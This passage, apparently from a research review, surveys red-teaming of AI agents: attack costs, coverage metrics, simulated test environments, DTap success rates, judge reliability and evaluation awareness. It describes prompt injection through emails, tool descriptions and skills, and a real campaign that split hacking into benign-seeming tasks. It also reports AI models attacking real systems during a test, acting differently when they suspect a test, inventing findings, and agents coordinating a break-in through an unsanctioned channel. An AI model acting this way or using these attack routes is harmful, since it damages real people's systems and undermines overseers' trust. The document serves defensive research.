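| STAC | 55 | 105 | 524 |
| TRACE | 103 | 27 | 3,824 |

The counts exclude running the attack on the target, sending follow-up messages and judging the result. X-AgentRed's runs averaged 23.2 tool calls and STAC's averaged 7.8, so the totals with these steps included may be closer together than the counts in the table.

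The cost of finding a failure also depends on how failures are judged. Jung and colleagues counted a failure only when two judging models agreed. On GPT-5.6 Sol, accepting either judge's verdict would have raised X-AgentRed's success rate from 19.6% to 50.0% and cut the apparent cost per failure by more than half.

*IterInject* (2026) counts attempts instead. Its program rewrites a planted instruction after each failure. Successful cases took an average of 3.0 attempts, ranging from 1.6 on the easiest of four models to 6.2 on the hardest. These averages exclude attempts on failed cases, so they understate the total attempts made per success. On the hardest model, 162 of 248 cases never succeeded.

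Dollar figures are even rarer. CheckMate's $0.68 per task was for breaking into ordinary software, not for attacking an AI agent. A trained attacker also takes computing power to train, and GPT-Red's training used about as much as a major stage of OpenAI's own model training.

Human checking can become the bottleneck. Jung and colleagues inspected all 192 of X-AgentRed's confirmed failures by hand, and *I Think, Therefore I Attack* reports a human review of all 1,200 transcripts. At five minutes per transcript, that review would take 100 hours. Running X-AgentRed's 1,000 scenarios 50 times each would produce 50,000 transcripts and more than a million tool calls.

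### Keeping the model of the agent up to date

A planner needs a description of the agent's tools, permissions and known weaknesses, but several parties can change these without the tester knowing. The developer writes the agent's instructions, another company may run some of its tools, and a third may update the language model.

Different changes to an agent create different testing work. Adding one tool to X-AgentRed's collection of 914 creates up to 1,828 new ordered pairs to consider, since the new tool could come before or after each existing one. A new permission can make previously excluded chains possible. Replacing the language model doesn't change the graph of tools but makes every measured success rate out of date, and rewriting the agent's instructions can do the same.

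Language models can now write most of these descriptions, so updates take less work, but tests of CVE2AP showed that the accuracy of such descriptions can be uncertain. Jung and colleagues name upkeep as a limitation of their method, but they did not measure how much work it takes because they tested the method on a fixed set of services. No published study seems to have tracked the work of keeping such a model current for months while an agent changes.

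Trained attackers can also go out of date. SIRAJ's small model did worse than DeepSeek-R1 on agents whose tools were all absent from its training, although it still did better than it had before training.

### Measuring coverage without a total

X-AgentRed found 192 failures and STAC found 105, but nobody knows how many there were to find. Researchers therefore measure coverage in other ways.

The simplest way to measure coverage is to count the categories of harm found. X-AgentRed produced at least one failure in each of its ten categories. An empty category shows testers where to look next, but filling every category shows only that the search found at least one failure of each kind on a human-written list.

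Another measure is the share of available tools that the agent used during testing. X-AgentRed covered 41.5% of its 914 tools on average, TRACE 23.7% and STAC 13.9%. The total number of tools is known, so testers can identify the ones no test has used. But as *AgentAssay* (2026) points out, a single trivial call counts as much as many varied ones. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) also checks connections, such as which agent may delegate to which. For a set of benchmarks with 49 agents and 47 tools, it lists 403 items to test. Testing all 403 would exercise every declared connection at least once, but not every combination of connections.

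Counting distinct tool sequences takes order into account, but different sequences can lead to failures with the same cause. A narrow search can also produce a high count. STAC produced 866 different sequences, compared with X-AgentRed's 998, using only a third as many tools.

A tester can plant weaknesses to create a known number of chains to find. ChainReactor, for example, rediscovered the known attack chains on three deliberately vulnerable machines. If a method finds eight of ten planted chains, its detection rate is 80%, but that rate applies to unknown failures only if they resemble the planted ones, and people can plant only weaknesses they have already thought of.

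*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures what an existing benchmark has missed. The method turns the benchmark's unsafe cases into short safety rules, gives the rules to the agent, and runs newly generated tests. A test that still ends in harm counts as not covered by the benchmark. This comes close to counting failures by the fix they need.

One paper concludes that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered, but its results vary widely. Across three older models, the uncovered share ranged from 5.6% to 78.0%, and for one of the three benchmarks it was below 20% in every test. In the same email environment, it was 56.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% with GPT-5. The measure therefore depends on both how well the model applies the rules and what the benchmark left out.

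Chen, Yan and colleagues also found that the uncovered share rose with the number of tests and then levelled off, which they interpret as broader coverage with diminishing returns. But a percentage normally levels off as a sample grows, even if the tests are still finding new kinds of failure. A count of distinct failures would be better evidence of diminishing returns.

The Good–Turing method, from statistics, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies it to machine learning systems. If 30 of 200 confirmed failures were the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next failure would be of a new kind is about 15%. The estimate applies only if the tester keeps searching in the same way, so it does not account for failures that search could never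 reach.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of failure. X-AgentRed's 192 failures followed 190 different planned paths, so the method gives a chance of about 98% that the next failure would follow a new path. If the same failures are sorted into the ten categories of harm instead, there is no new category left to find, because all ten already had examples.

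## How well test results carry over to deployed agents

A failure in a test matters to users only if the deployed agent would fail the same way. Tests can differ from real use in the software around the agent, the attacker's knowledge and access, and the agent itself. Some of these differences make an agent look safer than it is and others make it look more dangerous, so testers cannot apply a single correction to their results.

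### Simulated tools and real software

The quickest way to build a test environment is to have a language model simulate the tools. When the agent tries to send an email, for example, the model writes the response an email service might return. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes an early example, ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 simulated 311 tools. An evaluation took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. People judged 68.8% of the failures it found to be real-world risks, so nearly a third were false alarms. That figure does not measure how many real failures the simulation missed.

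Multi-step failures are especially hard to simulate this way because there are no files or accounts behind the tools, so the model has to track every change itself. In the patent example, it would have to track which copies of the document still existed over three calls. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of language models as simulators, cites earlier evidence that their predictions become less accurate as linked changes accumulate. DREAM's sandbox depends on a language model in the same way.

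Simulators have become more convincing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the simulating model received several aids, including a searchable record of past tool calls and their responses. Another model then compared the real last turn of a conversation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated turn 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a simulator that is convincing for one turn can still fail to keep a file consistent over forty tool calls, and for a new tool it has no past calls to search.

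Scripted mock tools, such as AgentDojo's bank and office, are small programs that imitate a service and store what the agent changes. They respond consistently, so a tester can repeat a run under the same conditions, but they contain only the functions and data that someone wrote for them. According to *LITMUS* (2026), most safety benchmarks for agents, including AgentDojo and AgentLAB, still run only in simulated environments.

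Testing an agent on real software in an isolated container comes closest to actual use. The agent edits real files and runs real commands, and some attacks fail for reasons that a mock tool would not reproduce. STAC's success rate, for instance, was far lower on a real file system and browser than in simulation. However, a tester cannot install a private copy of every online service, and experimenting on the live service may hurt other people. *SafeSearch* (2025) uses simulated search results because manipulating a real search engine's rankings could harm its ordinary users. Network testers have a similar problem. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) notes that they have no agreed measure of a simulation's accuracy, and that a faithful replica of each target network costs too much.

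Realism can also make a test dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in a test of their hacking skill, to match the tools an attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents acted against real systems, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs as they happened. Those agents were playing attackers, but a target agent with a live connection could also cause real harm, for example by emailing private data to a stranger.

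### DTap

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extensive attempt so far to combine realism with control. The platform, released in May 2026, has more than 50 simulated environments in 14 domains, including travel, finance, law, medicine and coding. The environments imitate services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and each has its own database and interface. Their tools have the same names, descriptions and formats as those of the real services, or of widely used community versions. A tester can reset an environment to any saved state and run many copies at once.

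The benchmark contains 2,806 ordinary tasks and 3,876 attacks. In 1,998 of the attacks, a third party plants something that the target agent will encounter, and in the other 1,878 the attacker is the user. An attacking agent wrote the attacks using a library of more than 200 strategies. It could change any combination of the user's prompt, a tool's description, an add-on skill and the contents of the environment. When an attack failed, the attacking agent received an explanation, for example that the target agent had never seen the planted email, and tried again for up to ten rounds.

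Chen and colleagues developed the attacks against one agent, which ran on GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents. They kept attacks that worked and replayed them unchanged on eight other combinations of software and model:

| Agent software | Model | Third-party attacks that succeeded | Attacks by the user that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
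| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |

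The paper calls Claude Code the most robust agent under both kinds of attack, but OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 resisted third-party attacks better. Attack success rates also differ widely between domains. Third-party attacks on the Gemini agent succeeded 84.2% of the time in travel and 13.9% in Windows tasks, so a company that runs an AI agent for travel would learn little from the overall rate.

Third-party attacks had a fairly low success rate against GPT-OSS-120B, but the agent also completed only 36.2% of its ordinary tasks. Some attacks probably failed because it could not finish the malicious task either. *LITMUS* credits an earlier benchmark with the term "security through incompetence" for this effect. It is poor protection because the attacks may succeed once a developer upgrades the model.

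With GPT-5.2 as the model, switching from OpenAI's software to OpenClaw cut the third-party rate from 46.7% to 35.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to better design of the software around the model. They may be right, but they developed the attacks against an agent in OpenAI's software, so the attacks may have suited that software better. To separate the two explanations, they would have to develop attacks against OpenClaw and replay them on OpenAI's software.

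All these rates come from reused attacks, so they probably understate how often an attacker who practised on a particular agent could succeed. But the benchmark contains only attacks that had already succeeded against one agent, so the rates are higher than a random set of attempts would produce.

Chen and colleagues argue that their results transfer to real services because their test tools closely copy the real ones. This is plausible for the agent's own decisions, because the agent reads the same tool descriptions in both settings. It is less plausible for the rest of the product, since a copy of an email service's core functions may lack the service's spam filter. None of the main experiments used a live service, so they can't settle whether the results transfer.

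Even at this degree of realism, the project took about 16,000 hours of work by 17 specialists over 20 months, or about 2.4 hours per task, plus about $120,000 in model usage fees.

### Checking the outcome and reading the transcript

Each attack in DTap comes with a program that checks the state of the environment afterwards, for example whether an unauthorised payment went through. Agents in OpenAI's and Google's software often made the harmful tool call and then refused, so a judge that read only the final reply would have recorded a refusal.

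A program can check only for harms defined beforehand, and a planned attack may cause one that nobody thought of. A safe final state is also ambiguous, because the agent may have resisted the attack or never come across it. Many testers therefore ask a language model to read the transcript. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, first checks the final state with a program and then sends only the unclear runs to a model. A human expert relabelled 76 of these runs and agreed with the model on 70 (92.1%). Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had actually read the planted text.

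Agreement between model judges and people is sometimes higher. For *SynChain* (2026), people checked 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts and reached the same verdict on 96. In the other four, the model had counted a failed attack as a success. The judge that Zhou and colleagues used for SIRAJ matched human labels on 94 of 100 cases.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports the lowest agreement, with its judge matching an individual person's label 78.1% of the time over 160 runs. Two people who labelled the same run agreed only slightly more often, 80.0% of the time. When they agreed, the judge matched their label in 85.2% of cases. The question was probably harder than in the other studies, because people had to decide whether the agent had respected its authority and safety limits over a whole conversation. The people checking SynChain's runs decided whether a particular attack had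 taken place.

The checking procedure affects the figures too. Reviewers for *Risky-Bench* (2026) corrected fewer than 5% of the verdicts they checked, but they saw each verdict before deciding, which may have encouraged them to accept it. The same study reports that two different models disagreed on only 3.4% of cases, but both models could have made the same mistakes.

A small error rate in the judge matters most for agents that rarely fail. If an attack works in 2% of runs, and the judge recognises every success but wrongly counts 5% of the failures as successes, the judge will report a success rate of 6.9% (0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98). About 71% of those reported successes will be false. The problem is worse if the same judge guides the search, as in T-MAP. Testers can reduce these errors by checking the state wherever possible and having people read the runs that the judge counts as successes.

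### What the attacker knows and can reach

STAC's attacker could see all of the agent's tools and data. An outsider at the other extreme can place one message where the agent might read it, but never sees the agent's response. Most attackers in this field have access somewhere between these two extremes.

DTap's results suggest that the place an attacker can reach makes a large difference:

| What the attacker changed | Success against Gemini 3 Pro in Google ADK | Success against Claude Code |
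|---|---|---|
| Contents of the environment, such as an email | 26.7% | 19.7% |
| A tool's description | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| An add-on skill | 83.3% | 27.8% |

Email attacks were the least successful, though they are the easiest to attempt. Anyone can send an email, but to alter a tool or a skill, an attacker must compromise its supplier or persuade the user to install a malicious one. The comparison is rough because each group contains different tasks. The figures for skills may also come from only 18 cases, since 15 and 5 successes out of 18 would give 83.3% and 27.8%.

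A developer testing an agent before release should usually give the attacker full access, because an attacker that can see the tools, the data and the agent's reasoning wastes fewer attempts when looking for weaknesses. Details that are secret at release may also leak later. After testing, the developer can check how much access each failure requires and first fix those that an outsider could exploit.

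To estimate the danger from outsiders, a test should limit the attacker to what outsiders can find out and where they can write, rather than giving it full access. The test can still allow practice attempts, because a criminal may be able to subscribe to the same product and practise in private, as GPT-Red did before attacking the vending-machine agent.

Testers must also estimate how often the agent would encounter the attack. If an agent reads a planted message 10% of the time, and the message works in 25% of those cases, the attack succeeds against 2.5% of users. An attacker who sent it to 100 users would have about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰) if the results were independent. The results may not be independent, because many organisations run the same agent. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns that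 shared software can make many agents fail together. The attack might then work on none of the 100 users or on many of them.

Most published success rates don't account for how often deployed agents encounter the conditions being tested. *SafeSearch* therefore describes its rate as a measure of how susceptible an agent is in a controlled simulation, not an estimate of how often deployed agents fail.

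### Permissions, confirmations and monitoring

A deployed agent may need permission to use certain tools, may have to ask the user before important actions, and may be monitored for abuse. Test agents often have none of these protections. Similarly, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard in the field to test models' hacking skill without the safeguards that accompany the released versions. Removing the protections makes sense if the aim is to learn what the model itself will do, but a tester who wants to learn what will happen to customers needs to test the whole product.

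How well a protection works depends on who the attacker is. Asking the user to confirm an action can stop an attack sent in a stranger's email, if the user reads the request and recognises the danger. It does nothing if the attacker has taken over the user's account, because the attacker can then approve the action. STAC assumes this kind of attacker, so adding confirmations to its tests would probably change little. A limit on which files the agent can delete would help in both cases.

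Deployed agents can also be more exposed than test agents. They may work for months, keep memories between sessions and acquire new tools. A test that resets the agent after every run cannot reveal a failure that takes weeks to develop. In a survey of 116 papers up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks building up across sessions. AgentLAB's memory-poisoning attacks come close.

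### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during safety audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had affected a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company reported little about how the choices changed.

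A model that suspects it is being tested may appear safer or less safe than it is in deployment. If it expects a trick, it may examine a planted instruction more carefully than it would in real use, and the test will then overstate its safety. If it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may do things that it would avoid if real people could be hurt.

Evidence on the second possibility comes from an incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's systems during an AISI test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so its belief that nothing was real does not fully explain its behaviour.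 Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same logic, a safe result is weaker evidence if the model suspected a test.

A tester could measure the effect by running the same attack in two environments that differ only in how artificial they look, for example with obviously invented names in one and realistic names in the other. If the success rates differ, the tester knows at least the direction of the bias.

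### Comparison with real events

Researchers can assemble a believable attack from steps that have each worked somewhere, but as Matsuoka stresses, this does not show that anyone has carried out the whole sequence. Two well-documented cases from 2025 show complete attacks, and there is no sign that an attack planner found or predicted either.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could have stolen internal data by sending a single email. The user did not have to click on anything, only ask Copilot a question that led it to read the email. The attack combined weaknesses in a filter for injected instructions, a filter for outside links in Copilot's answers, and restrictions on the websites the application could contact. Researchers at the security company Aim found the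 flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft, which fixed it in May. The public learned of it in June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that criminals had used it.

A graph of Copilot's abilities would have shown the general danger, since the assistant had all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta". But the working attack depended on a gap in each defence, and descriptions of an agent's tools do not include such gaps. A mock office without the filters would have been misleading, because it would have let through simpler attacks that the real product blocked and would not have shown whether the real filters could fail. Aim's researchers found the attack before any of the planners for AI agents described above had been published, so this case is not evidence against planners.

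The other case was a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Their software divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results.

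The tactic resembles STAC's, which Li, He and colleagues released in the same month, so researchers had anticipated the general idea but not this operation. STAC's short chains stay within one conversation, whereas this operation ran for days over many sessions, with separate software keeping track of the plan. Claude also could not see whether the individual tasks were authorized. Scanning a company's network is normal work for a security firm with the company's permission, but these attackers only pretended to have it. Their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, which a test of one conversation would leave out.

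Two cases are too few to show how often planners find real attacks in advance. A developer could collect better evidence by recording a planner's findings before each release and comparing them with the flaws that outsiders later report.

Attack planning also does not model failures that have no outside attacker. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.
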